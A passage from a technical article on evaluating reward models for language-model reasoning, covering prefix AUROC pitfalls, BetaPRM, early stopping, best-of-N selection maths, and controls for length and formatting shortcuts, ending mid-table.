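A quicker check is to compute the AUROC using final length as the score. In *ReasonOps* (2026), reasoning trace length had a within-problem AUROC of 0.551, so on similar data, cutting by percentage would probably leak little information about correctness through length. Pooling across problems can increase the leak, because hard problems tend to get longer solutions and more wrong ones.

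With fixed token cuts, carrying forward the scores of finished completions can inflate the AUROC. Suppose half the correct and half the wrong completions finish before token 200, and the reward model gives 2 to the finished correct ones, −2 to the finished wrong ones, and 0 to every completion still in progress. The AUROC at token 200 is 0.875 if the evaluator carries the final scores forward, but 0.5 on the completions still in progress, which are the only ones a system could stop.

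Dropping the finished completions avoids this but changes the test set from one cut to the next. At 200 tokens, Masoomi and colleagues had dropped 16 of the 0.5B model's 258 solutions, including every solution to two of the problems. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports AUROCs of up to 0.801 at the 300th token on GSM8K, and they rise as more of the trace becomes visible. If the calculation leaves out finished traces, part of that rise could come from the changing test set.

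### Labelling a prefix by its chance of success

Labelling each prefix with the share of sampled continuations that reach the right answer gives an estimate of the ceiling, but it requires generating a lot of text. Later prefixes need less new text, but sampling 16 continuations at each of nine cuts still adds about as much text per completion as 72 full completions. For a test set of 500 completions, that is equivalent to generating 36,000 more. Using only the cuts at 20% and 50% reduces the extra text per completion to the equivalent of about 21 full completions.

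Small samples also make the ceiling look too high. If every prefix had a true chance of exactly 0.5, the ceiling would be 0.50. But the observed shares would still vary by luck, and the formula would give about 0.64 with 16 continuations and 0.77 with four. An evaluator can guard against this by using eight of the 16 continuations to rank the prefixes and the other eight as the outcomes to predict, which gives 0.50 on average in this example. When prefixes do differ, the noisy ranking makes this estimate a little low, so on average the true ceiling lies between the two estimates.

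Li and colleagues handle the same noise in training. A standard process reward model of this kind learns to reproduce the observed share, as if 11 successes in 16 meant a true chance of exactly 0.69. BetaPRM instead learns to make the observed count probable. Its predicted chance $\mu$ and concentration $\kappa$ define a Beta distribution over the true chance, with $\alpha = \mu\kappa$ and $\beta = (1-\mu)\kappa$, and the main loss is the negative logarithm of

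$$p(K \mid N) = \binom{N}{K}\,\frac{B(K+\alpha,\; N-K+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\,\beta)},$$

where $K$ of $N$ continuations succeed and $B$ is the Beta function. For a predicted chance of 0.7, a confident model with $\kappa$ at 99 gives a probability of 19% to 11 successes in 16 and 0.9% to six. With $\kappa$ at 4, the probabilities are 9% and 4%. Confidence pays off when the count lands near the prediction and costs a lot when it doesn't. A further penalty discourages high $\kappa$ wherever $\mu$ and the observed share disagree.

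The two outputs distinguish cases that would look the same with a single score. If $\mu$ is 0.5 and $\kappa$ is high, BetaPRM predicts that success and failure are about equally likely. If $\mu$ is 0.5 and $\kappa$ is low, the prefix might be nearly certain to succeed or to fail, but the prediction is too uncertain to show which.

The chance of success also depends on which language model finishes the text. A small model might correctly complete a good but difficult start one time in five, and a larger one nine times in ten. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *AURORA*, argue that labels made by sampling continuations tie a reward model to the language model that wrote the continuations and make it generalise poorly to others. Nikulkov also cautions that an expected outcome does not measure the prefix's intrinsic quality. The evaluator should generate continuations with the same language model,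 sampling temperature and token limit as the intended system, and report all three.

### Predicting the outcome or finding the mistake

A solution can recover from a mistake, so a reward model that predicts outcomes well may still be poor at finding errors. ProcessBench, a widely used test of error finding, contains solutions by various language models to problems from four mathematics datasets. According to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), each solution is labeled with the position of its first wrong step or marked as having none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on error-free ones. A model that located the first error in 40% of flawed solutions and correctly found no error in 90% of error-free ones would score 55.

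These F1 scores come from models with different kinds of training label:

| Training label | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of sampled continuations | 35.2 | 38.8 | 17.9 | 18.9 | 27.7 |
| Correctness of the final answer | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
| Correctness of each step | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

The top row comes from *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) and the other two from Nikulkov. The labels can't account for the whole gap, because the step-trained model has 72 billion parameters and Nikulkov's has 8 billion. But *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which compared several models under the same setup, also concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for this test.

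Nikulkov's model falls further behind on the harder datasets. One likely reason is how scores are converted into error locations. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, for instance, marks the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error. If the score is a chance of success, a correct first step on a hard problem may score 0.3 and be wrongly marked. A sudden drop between steps is better evidence of a mistake than a low score. When Nikulkov gave the model a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the score dropped sharply at the 10 and partly recovered on the later, correct numbers.

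Progress in choosing among finished solutions may not carry over to finding errors in individual steps. BetaPRM's training improved its choice among finished solutions on all four base models that Li and colleagues tried, but its F1 on a step-error test stayed within about 1.2 points of standard training.

PRMBench tests whether a model can find every wrong step, including those after the first, according to *GPRM* (2026). *AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers systems that use tools, and found that even the strongest models it tested judged too many steps correct. A reward model's prefix AUROC does not directly predict its results on any of these benchmarks.

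### Stopping weak completions early

The main practical use of an early score is to stop completions that are likely to fail. Even a score that gave each completion's exact chance of ending correct would stop some that would have ended correct. For example, if half the completions have a 0.8 chance of ending correct and the other half have a 0.2 chance, stopping the weaker half removes 80% of the completions that would end wrong and 20% of those that would end correct.

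Nath and colleagues tried this on their 50 solutions per problem. They discarded any solution whose similarity to the average preferred training solution was below zero, then chose the answer by a vote among the remaining solutions.

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions discarded | 35.9% | 65.6% |
| Tokens saved | 25.5% | 55.6% |
| Solutions correct, before and after | 74.9%, 84.0% | 40.2%, 52.0% |
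| Majority-vote accuracy, before and after | 84.8%, 86.0% | 55.6%, 59.6% |

On MATH, the reported shares imply that the filter removed roughly 55% of the correct solutions and 72% of the wrong ones. The vote improved anyway, because the right answer only has to be the most common one left. A system that had to return every correct solution, or had only a few samples per problem, might do worse with the same filter.

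This experiment used the similarity value, so it doesn't directly test the reward scores behind the prefix AUROC curves, although the two were closely correlated on unfinished GSM8K solutions. The token savings are also calculated as if generation stopped at the first negative value, and they exclude the compute needed to run a 7-billion-parameter reward model alongside a language model of the same size. A vote among 22 randomly chosen solutions would also save 56% of the tokens and might lose little accuracy. But the filter beat the vote among all 50, which a random subset would not be expected to do.

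A rule that checks every token can also stop far more good completions than a point on the prefix curve indicates, because each point describes only one check. If ten independent checks each wrongly stopped 5% of the completions that would have been correct, together they would stop about 40% of them. Real checks on the same text often stop the same completions, so the loss would be smaller. One can evaluate such a rule by computing the AUROC of the lowest score so far instead of the current score.

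*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that rejects candidates partway through a reasoning step. It generates the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of a step for each candidate, scores them with a process reward model and finishes only the best. On three mathematics tests with 3-billion-parameter language models, the paper reports 1.4 to 9 times less computation with no loss of accuracy.

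That accuracy result is stronger evidence than the paper's supporting correlation, which exceeds 0.9 after 64 tokens but compares the early score with the same reward model's later score. The paper's simple model of this correlation treats a completion's score as the sum of independent token scores, which gives a correlation of $\sqrt{\tau/L}$ after $\tau$ of $L$ tokens. The same formula would hold if the token scores were pure noise. The paper's bound on the risk of rejecting the best candidate, $(N-1)\,e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}$, also defines "best" by the final reward. With 64 candidates and a score gap $\Delta$ four times the noise $\sigma$, the bound is above 1, so it places no limit on the risk.

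Li and colleagues used BetaPRM's reliability estimate to decide when to stop writing solutions. Their system wrote solutions in batches and stopped once the top solution's pessimistic score exceeded every other solution's optimistic score. Otherwise, it went back to a doubtful step in a competing solution and continued from there. Compared with always writing 16 solutions, this saved 17% to 34% of tokens and slightly raised accuracy on all four tests of mathematics with images. A version that used a standard reward model and ignored uncertainty saved more tokens but lost accuracy. On one test, MathVision, this version reached 21.4% accuracy with 738,000 tokens, compared with 26.0% with 965,000 for BetaPRM. Some of that difference may come from the reward models rather than the stopping rule.

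Two papers from 2026 disagree about how well the opening of a solution predicts whether it will be correct. *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* argues that language models rarely recover from a flawed start, and trains a component to end such attempts. *Early Signals, Strong Decisions* warns that confidence scores from early tokens are unreliable because the text is incomplete and ambiguous, yet it also reports large token savings from using prefixes to guide sampling. Both can be right, since a noisy score may be good enough to thin out a large pool of attempts but too weak to decide whether to stop any one of them. *Cut Your Losses!* also notes that the field has no standard way to evaluate these methods. A fair comparison would set the stopping threshold on one group of problems, test it on another, and give the same token budget to a system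 that starts fewer completions and finishes them all.

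## Choosing the best of several completions

Best-of-N sampling draws N completions to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. When N is 2, the within-prompt AUROC and the language model's success rate determine exactly how often the kept completion is correct. For larger N, two reward models with the same AUROC can give very different results, because the outcome depends increasingly on which completions get the highest scores.

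### Two samples

Suppose a language model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, and someone draws two independent completions. With probability $p^2$ both are correct, and any choice succeeds. With probability $(1-p)^2$ both are wrong, and any choice fails. In the remaining cases, which have probability $2p(1-p)$, one is correct and one is wrong. The correct one then scores higher with probability $A$, the AUROC on that prompt, if a coin flip settles ties. So

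$$P(\text{best of 2 is correct}) = p^2 + 2p(1-p)A.$$

Subtracting $p$, the accuracy of a single completion, gives the gain from the second sample:

$$\text{gain} = p(1-p)(2A-1).$$

The gain is zero at an AUROC of 0.5 and negative below it. The gain is largest when $p$ is 0.5, where a perfect reward model adds 25 percentage points and one with an AUROC of 0.80 adds 15. On a hard prompt where $p$ is 0.1, an AUROC of 0.80 adds only 5.4 points.

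Over a set of prompts, the average gain weights each prompt's AUROC by $p(1-p)$, so an evaluator predicting best-of-2 accuracy should use the pair-weighted average of the within-prompt AUROCs rather than the plain average. In the earlier example, the reward model has an AUROC of 0.9 on evenly split prompts and 0.6 on an equal number of prompts where one completion in 32 is correct. Using the pair-weighted average of 0.87 gives the correct best-of-2 gain of 10.3 points, while using the plain average of 0.75 gives 7.0 points.

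### Two curves with an area of 0.80

Two invented reward models show what AUROC leaves open when N is larger.

The "right-spotting" model scores 60% of correct completions above every wrong one, and the other 40% have the same score distribution as the wrong ones. Its ROC curve rises to 0.6 at a false positive rate of zero and then runs straight to the top right corner, so the area under it is 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.80.

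The "error-spotting" model scores 60% of wrong completions below every correct one. The other 40% have the same score distribution as the correct ones. Its ROC curve rises in a straight line to 1 at a false positive rate of 0.4 and stays there, so the area under it is again 0.4/2 + 0.6 = 0.80.

Let $p$ be 0.1. With the right-spotting model, each draw has a 6% chance of being a correct completion that outscores every wrong one. A large enough sample will almost certainly contain such a completion, and the model will pick it. The accuracy is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.94^{N-1}$.

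With the error-spotting model, each draw has a 54% chance of being an obvious mistake. The other 46% consists of 10% correct completions and 36% wrong ones that can't be distinguished from them by score. Unless all N draws are obvious mistakes, the pick comes from this mixture and is correct with probability 0.10/0.46, or 21.7%, for any N. The accuracy is therefore $0.217 \times (1 - 0.54^N)$.

| N | Perfect reward model | Right-spotting model | Error-spotting model |
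|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 41.6% | 21.6% |
| 32 | 96.6% | 86.8% | 21.7% |
| Limit | 100% | 100% | 21.7% |

A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee a better pick either. If the error-spotting model recognised 70% of wrong completions instead of 60%, its AUROC would be 0.85. It would then pick a correct completion more often than the right-spotting model at N = 2 (16.3% against 15.4%), but less often from N = 3 onwards, and never more than 27% of the time.

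### Very large samples

With very many completions, the winner's score is so high that few others reach it. At a threshold that strict, only the lower left corner of the ROC curve matters. Let $L$ be the curve's slope there. If a tiny share $F$ of wrong completions passes, so does a share of about $LF$ of the correct ones, and the fraction of passing completions that are correct is

$$\frac{pLF}{pLF + (1-p)F} = \frac{pL}{pL + 1 - p}.$$

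*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-N accuracy tends to this value if the curve starts at zero and is smooth near the corner. If the curve starts above zero, as it does for the right-spotting model, accuracy tends to 100%. The error-spotting model has $L$ = 2.5, which gives 0.25/1.15, the 21.7% in the table.

If a correct completion is $L$ times as likely as a wrong one to get a top score, choosing the highest-scoring completion from a very large sample multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $L$. Raising accuracy from 10% to 90% changes the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, so $L$ must be 81.

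Graders that only accept or reject have the same kind of limit. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that submits a random accepted completion. If the grader accepts 80% of correct completions and 1% of wrong ones, and $p$ is 0.1, the system is right 33% of the time with five samples. A grader that never accepted wrong completions would give 34%, so accepting some wrong completions makes little difference at this point. But with unlimited samples, the system's accuracy levels off at 90%, because about one in ten accepted completions is wrong.

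Between these extremes, Dorner and colleagues give an exact formula for any N of at least 2:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - (1-p)\,N \int_0^1 \psi(F)^{N-1}\, dF, \qquad \psi(F) = (1-p)(1-F) + p\,\big(1-T(F)\big),$$

where $T(F)$ is the true positive rate at false positive rate $F$. The quantity $\psi(F)$ is the chance that a random completion scores below the threshold for $F$. Raising it to the power $N-1$ gives the chance that a wrong completion at that threshold beats all the others. The integral, with the factors in front, adds up all the ways a wrong completion can win.

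### When more samples make the pick worse

Best-of-N accuracy can also fall as N grows. Suppose 2% of wrong completions score higher than every correct completion, and the reward model ranks everything else perfectly. Its AUROC is 0.98. If each completion is correct with probability $p = 0.5$, accuracy is 50% with one sample and 93% with six. Larger samples are more likely to include an overrated completion, so accuracy drops to 72% with 32 samples and 37% with 100, and approaches zero as N grows further. The ROC curve's slope at the lower-left corner is zero because the first completions to pass as the threshold falls are all wrong.

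Dorner and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. The curve in this example is flat at first and then jumps. An AUROC close to 1 doesn't rule this out, since the flat part covers only 2% of the horizontal axis.

Results at small N don't rule out a fall in accuracy at larger N. Dorner and colleagues consider a reward model whose accuracy doesn't tend to 100% as N grows. They show that another set of scores can match its accuracy as closely as one likes up to any chosen N, even though the accuracy from those scores eventually tends to zero. A third set can match it just as closely and give accuracy that tends to 100%.

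Their experiments, which used language models as graders, illustrate the problem. On one GSM8K question, several graders gave almost the same best-of-N accuracy up to N = 3 and then diverged. Across the whole GSM8K test set, graders with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters did equally well with few samples but diverged with more. For individual questions, the researchers estimated the ROC curve from 1,000 sampled responses and used it to predict accuracy, with a close match. They tested the predictions on the same responses, so the match is better evidence that the formula is correct than that it would predict accuracy well on fresh samples.

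### Stopping at the first good score

Rejection sampling draws completions one at a time and returns the first to score above a threshold. With the right-spotting model and a threshold above every wrong completion, it takes 16.7 draws on average and is always right. Best-of-17 is right 67% of the time. With the error-spotting model, rejection sampling reaches the 21.7% ceiling after an average of 2.2 draws, while best-of-2 reaches 15.4%. Dorner and colleagues prove that both methods have the same limit and that, if the curve is concave, rejection sampling does at least as well as best-of-N for the same average number of draws.

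The advantage depends on setting a suitable threshold for each prompt, which is hard because Bradley–Terry scores aren't comparable across prompts. Best-of-N needs no threshold, and the compute it uses is known in advance.

### Top picks on mathematics problems

On MATH, the Q-Function model trained by Nath and colleagues was better than their standard model at picking a correct solution from 50. Its top pick was right on 51.7% of problems, but a majority vote over the answers, which uses no reward model, was right on 55.6%.

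The researchers also held votes among only the highest-scoring solutions:

| MATH solutions that vote | Standard model | Q-Function model |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 43.8% | 51.7% |
| Top 5 | 54.0% | 59.7% |
| Top 10 | 56.0% | 59.5% |
| Top 25 | 56.5% | 57.8% |
| All 50 | 55.6% | 55.6% |

The Q-Function model's scores are therefore mainly useful for choosing which solutions to include in a vote. A vote among its top five solutions beats a vote among all solutions by about four points. Selecting with the standard model helps by at most one point, and only if the vote includes at least ten solutions. On GSM8K, the Q-Function model's top pick (84.6%) is about as accurate as the full vote (84.8%), and a vote among its top five reaches 86.2%.

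The paper also gives the share of correct solutions among each top group, from which one can work out the share at different ranks:

| Rank among 50 MATH solutions | Correct, standard model | Correct, Q-Function model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.8% | 51.7% |
| 2 to 5 | 46.3% | 51.0% |
| 6 to 10 | 48.0% | 49.5% |
| 11 to 25 | 45.6% | 44.8% |
| 26 to 50 | 34.3% | 33.4% |

The standard and Q-Function models separate the top half of the solutions from the bottom half about equally well, but they differ at the very top, and best-of-N uses only the top-ranked solution. The standard model's top-ranked solution is correct less often than those it ranks sixth to tenth. By an estimate from these shares, its pick from a random five of the 50 solutions would be correct roughly 46% of the time. Its best-of-N accuracy therefore appears to fall as N rises from five to 50, while the Q-Function model's accuracy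 rises from about 48% to 51.7%.

Voting works when correct solutions agree and wrong ones give many different answers. If 30% of solutions are correct and no wrong answer exceeds 20%, a large enough vote will be right, but it will be wrong if 40% share the same wrong answer. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) describes an advantage of best-of-N in such cases: a strong scorer can find correct answers that are too rare to win a vote.

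### Falling curves on code

Frick and colleagues plotted curves for best-of-N selection, which they call best-of-K, with K running from 1 to 32. Each curve shows how often the reward model's pick is correct, alongside the accuracy of a perfect choice. On the Python problems of MBPP-Plus, the curves of many reward models rise and then fall. The fall is over-optimisation, in which selecting more strongly for a high score lowers true quality.

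PPE summarises each curve with three numbers. The first is the maximum, which is the highest accuracy at any K. The second is the end score, which is the accuracy at K = 32. Any difference between the two is how far accuracy has fallen from its peak. The third is the average squared error against the perfect choice. With yes-or-no labels, this is how often the reward model picks a wrong completion when a correct one was available, averaged over all K.

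The maximum score over all K overstates how well a reward model performs if its score falls at larger K, because a developer has to choose K before seeing the result. The end score, at K = 32, is noisy because each prompt has only 32 completions and so contributes a single pick. With about 511 prompts, the standard error is around 2 points, so a fall of 1 or 2 points could be chance.

PPE's accuracies on same-prompt pairs help explain the shapes of the curves. On MBPP-Plus, the trained reward models' accuracies range from 0.74 for Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B to 0.44 for InternLM2-7B-Reward, which reached 0.73 on MATH. By the best-of-2 formula, a reward model with an accuracy of 0.44 should do worse with two programs than with one. Seven of the nine trained models with both measures have accuracies above 0.5, so their curves should rise at first. If one of those curves later falls, wrong programs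 must be over-represented among the programs that the model scores highest.

*Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) describes a mistake that could cause this. Its reward models gave high scores to programs that look right but fail when run, for example because they use the wrong division operator or change a list while looping over it. A quick filter caught such programs, which the reward models had ranked about 31 places too high on average. The program writers and the reward models all came from the Qwen family, so the size of the effect may differ with other models. Running a few quick tests before ranking would remove some of the programs that most harm best-of-N results.

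On coding tasks, success can keep rising as the number of attempts grows. In *SWE-World* (2026), a language model wrote up to eight attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and a second model picked one. When the paper's own model, SWR-32B, did the picking, success rose steadily from 55.0% with one attempt to 68.2% with eight. SWR-32B predicts a test report before judging each attempt. With two other models, success reached 59.4% and 59.6%, levelling off at about five attempts for one and fluctuating from three for the other. *SWE-World* attributes SWR-32B's advantage to the predicted test reports, but SWR-32B was also trained differently from both other models and differs in size from one of them, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

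### Measures to report beside AUROC

A best-of-N curve tests selection directly. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) reports both AUROC and best-of-N accuracy, and treats the latter as the primary measure for choosing among finished answers. The curve needs no extra completions beyond those for within-prompt AUROC. Sort a prompt's $n$ completions from highest score to lowest, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th is correct and 0 if not. Averaged over every possible subset of size N, the accuracy is

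$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{N}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \binom{n-i}{N-1},$$

because the $i$-th completion wins only in subsets whose other members all rank below it.

In the first section's example, the correct completions rank 1, 2, 4 and 6 out of eight. With N = 2 there are 28 subsets, and the top-ranked completion is correct in 7 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 19 of them, or 68%. These 19 are the 13 correctly ordered pairs behind the AUROC plus the 6 pairs in which both completions are correct. With N = 4, the top-ranked completion is correct in 59 of 70 subsets, or 84%. The evaluator then averages over prompts. A curve meant to predict accuracy in use should include prompts whose completions are all wrong or all correct. PPE leaves these out, so its curves describe only prompts where the choice affects correctness.

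The partial area under the curve, pAUC, measures how well a reward model performs at low false positive rates. With the false positive rate capped at 0.1 and the area rescaled so that chance is 0.5, the right-spotting model gets 0.80 and the error-spotting model 0.54. A sensible cap depends on N. The highest-scoring of $m$ wrong completions has a false positive rate of about $1/(m+1)$ on average. With 32 samples and $p$ at 0.5, about 16 completions are wrong and this rate is 1/17, or about 6%, so the curve around 30% hardly affects which completion is picked.

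The number of completions per prompt limits both measures. With 16 wrong completions, the false positive rate changes in steps of about 6%, so the curve can't show what happens at 1%. Testing how well a reward model chooses among 500 completions requires several hundred completions per prompt, at least on a small set of prompts.

When answers can be compared, the evaluator should also report the accuracy of a majority vote over the same N completions. A reward model that doesn't beat the vote may still improve it by filtering the completions first, as on MATH. A simple vote doesn't work for programs and essays, which rarely match word for word, so the natural baseline for them is the accuracy of a random completion.

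The comparison should include the compute used for scoring, because a reward model has to process every completion, which voting doesn't require. This extra compute can be small. Li and Zhu report that their scorer, HSRM, has about 2 million parameters and reuses representations that the language model has already computed. It matched or beat a text-based scorer with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 combinations of language model and mathematics test.

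## Checking for length, style and other stand-ins for correctness

A reward model can rank correct completions above wrong ones by relying on a stand-in, a feature that happens to correlate with correctness in the test set, such as length, formatting or which language model wrote the text. This can raise AUROC as much as judging correctness can.

RewardBench is a widely used set of preference pairs. In its mathematics pairs, the correct solution always puts the final answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always puts it under an "# Answer" heading, as Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found in *reWordBench*. A program that checked only for the box would get an AUROC of 1 on these pairs.

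Most stand-ins are weaker. Suppose half the completions in a test set come from a strong language model that is right 80% of the time, and half from a weak one that is right 40% of the time. The strong model then wrote two thirds of the correct completions and a quarter of the wrong ones. By the earlier formula for two-valued signals, a scorer that detected only the strong model's writing style would get an AUROC of 0.71. A scorer that checks only whether a completion states a final answer can also get a high AUROC if many of the wrong completions ran out of tokens before reaching one.

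### The length rule in PPE

PPE includes a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which judges completions by length. It apparently prefers longer ones. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a post about PPE, reports that the baseline agrees with 59.81% of human votes on hard prompts, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that length is a dominant style factor in such votes. The table gives its AUROC on each test, the AUROC of the opposite rule, and those of two trained reward models:

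| Test | Length rule | Length rule reversed | Athene-RM-70B | Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.792 | 0.631 |
| MATH | 0.528 | 0.472 | 0.760 | 0.617 |
| GPQA | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.603 | 0.541 |
| MBPP-Plus | 0.330 | 0.670 | 0.661 | 0.710 |
| IFEval | 0.511 | 0.489 | 0.594 | 0.594 |

On MBPP-Plus, the reversed length rule beats all of the 13 trained reward models except OffsetBias, including Athene, which has the best average over the five tests. Pooling across prompts doesn't explain this, because the order is the same on same-prompt pairs. The length rule scores the correct program higher in 31% of those pairs, so the reversed rule would be right in about 69%, between Athene (68%) and OffsetBias (74%).

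Athene might reach 0.661 by spotting bugs or by judging programs by their length. The AUROC alone is no evidence that it spots bugs, because counting characters does just as well. OffsetBias could lead because it is better at analysing code or because it favours short programs, and the AUROC doesn't show which. InternLM2-7B-Reward has the opposite pattern, with 0.718 on MATH and 0.464 on MBPP-Plus, which would make sense if it favoured long programs.

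On MATH, solution length barely predicts correctness, so a simple preference for longer or shorter solutions can't explain Athene's AUROC of 0.760, though some other stand-in for correctness could.

### Scoring with the feature alone

Every AUROC needs a trivial baseline such as response length, tested in both directions. An evaluator who tried only "longer is better" on MBPP-Plus would get 0.330 and might conclude that length doesn't help, although "shorter is better" would get 0.670. On a small test set, it is safer to choose the direction on half the prompts and measure the AUROC on the other half, because choosing the better direction after seeing the results turns a chance result of 0.46 into 0.54.

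Many features are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that mark bold text. An evaluator can compute an AUROC for each count, or train a small classifier on all of them and test it on new prompts.

A classifier that takes length groups as input can also detect a relationship that changes direction, which a rule like "shorter is better" or "longer is better" can't fully capture. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of AI descriptions of chest X-rays, sorted responses into fifths by length. Invented findings appeared in 59% of the shortest fifth, 35% of the next and 97% of the longest.

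Length has been a strong baseline in related work. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple length statistics often match or beat more sophisticated detectors of false statements in language models' answers. Length alone predicted correctness on open-ended mathematics with an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), though some of that predictive power may reflect differences in difficulty between problems.

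The same paper shows how another signal can reflect solution length. Counting hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH problems, but long solutions contain more words of every kind. Removing the part of the count that length predicts lowered the AUROC to 0.474.

A reward model's lead over the baseline needs a paired bootstrap interval, like any other difference between two scorers. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) computes one for each score's lead over token count.

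### When the grader favours the same feature

The choice of grader can make a stand-in such as length look better than it is. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) evaluated eight ways of scoring a language model's uncertainty, using seven graders to label the same kinds of answers. Length-only baselines were competitive when the graders compared words or text embeddings with a reference answer, but ranked last when the graders were language models.

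ROUGE-L F1, a popular grader, can mark a correct answer wrong for being longer than the reference. It finds the longest sequence of words that the answer shares with the reference, divides the sequence's length by the length of each, and takes the harmonic mean of the two results. If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris", the shared sequence is one word, which is one sixth of the answer and all of the reference, so the F1 is 0.29. Researchers often set the pass mark at 0.5, which would make this answer "wrong", although the one-word answer "Paris" would score 1.

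If labels wrongly mark long answers as incorrect more often than short ones, any score that falls with length gets an inflated AUROC. Santilli and colleagues found that language-model graders agreed best with people on 450 human-labelled answers, and they recommend using such graders after checking them against human labels for each new task. This is less of a problem when a reward model is evaluated by final-answer matching, but a grader that can't find the answer in a long completion has a similar effect.

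### Comparing completions of similar length

A reward model that beats the baseline may still owe much of its AUROC to length. Matched-pair AUROC removes most of that contribution:

1. For each correct completion, find the wrong completions to the same prompt that have nearly the same length.
2. Compute the share of these pairs in which the correct completion scores higher.
3. Repeat the calculation with length as the score. The result should be close to 0.5, and if it isn't, the matching is too loose.
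4. Report how many pairs and prompts remain.

The table takes the eight completions from the first section and gives them invented lengths.

| Label | Score | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 2.1 | 118 |
| correct | 1.4 | 124 |
| correct | 0.3 | 121 |
| correct | −0.2 | 242 |
| wrong | 1.0 | 120 |
| wrong | 0.1 | 239 |
| wrong | −0.5 | 247 |
| wrong | −1.2 | 244 |

The reward model orders 13 of the 16 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.81. Ranking shorter responses higher orders 12 correctly, for 0.75. Only six pairs have lengths within 10 tokens of each other. The reward model orders four of those correctly, for a matched-pair AUROC of 0.67, while length orders three correctly, for 0.50. The reward model's scores may reflect something beyond length, but much less than 0.81 suggests, and six pairs are far too few to be sure.

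Splitting the pairs by whether the correct completion is shorter or longer uses all 16 of them. The reward model gets all 12 pairs right where the correct completion is shorter, but only one of the four where it is longer. Relying on length, with a preference for shorter completions, would produce this kind of gap.

To check whether length explains a pooled AUROC, researchers often compute AUROC within length groups. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for two detectors of ungrounded text. Its own detector scored 0.955 to 0.980 across the four quarters of the length range, and the competing one scored 0.894 to 0.968. The share of positive cases rose from 45% in the shortest quarter to 70% in the longest, so ranking outputs by quarter alone would give an AUROC of about 0.59. Length therefore explains little of either result. The longest tenth of outputs contained only 31 cases,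 too few to establish which detector was better there.

Responses grouped by length still vary somewhat in length within each group, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* warns that grouping doesn't isolate the causal effect of length. Sometimes grouping isn't possible because almost all the responses are the same length. On one of that paper's datasets, 99.45% of the valid responses from Llama 2 13B reached the 256-token limit.

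Matching solutions by length can also leave out some failures that a good reward model would detect from the reasoning. If a language model makes a mistake and then tries again, the mistake makes its solution longer, so comparing only solutions of equal length can exclude that failure.

### Changing the style but not the correctness

Matching fails when a feature completely separates correct completions from incorrect ones, as the answer format does in RewardBench's mathematics pairs. The evaluator then has to edit the completions, changing one feature without affecting correctness, and should rerun the grader to confirm that the labels still hold.

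Wu and colleagues swapped the two answer formats, so that correct solutions had the heading and wrong ones had the box. This could lower a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. A model that relied only on format would have fallen to about zero, so the model that scored 73% mostly used the content. But the format still changed its choice on more than a fifth of the pairs.

It helps to make the same edit to both correct and wrong responses before editing only one group. For example, an evaluator could strip the comments from every MBPP-Plus program in PPE. If AUROC fell sharply, either the comments had helped the reward model distinguish correct programs from wrong ones, or the model handles code without comments poorly. The evaluator could then strip comments from only the correct programs, and later from only the wrong ones. A large difference between those two results would show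 that comments raise or lower the score.

*reWordBench* uses 28 types of edit, including paraphrases, typing errors and shortened variable names in programs. Of seven conventional reward models, the one that did best on the original pairs was no longer the best under 18 of these edits. Some edits are designed to mislead the model, such as adding "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the wrong one, so failing them is weak evidence about ordinary use. The paraphrases are more realistic, but a language model wrote them, and Wu and colleagues caution that they may not keep the exact meaning.

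*RM-Bench* (2024) builds style changes into the test itself, with human annotators checking correctness. Each prompt has three correct and three wrong responses, written in a concise style, in detailed plain text and in detailed Markdown. *AdaJudge* (2026) explains how the nine resulting comparisons divide into three groups:

| Group | Style of the correct response | Accuracy of a scorer that prefers elaborate style |
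|---|---|---|
| Easy | more elaborate than the wrong one | 100% |
| Normal | the same | 50% |
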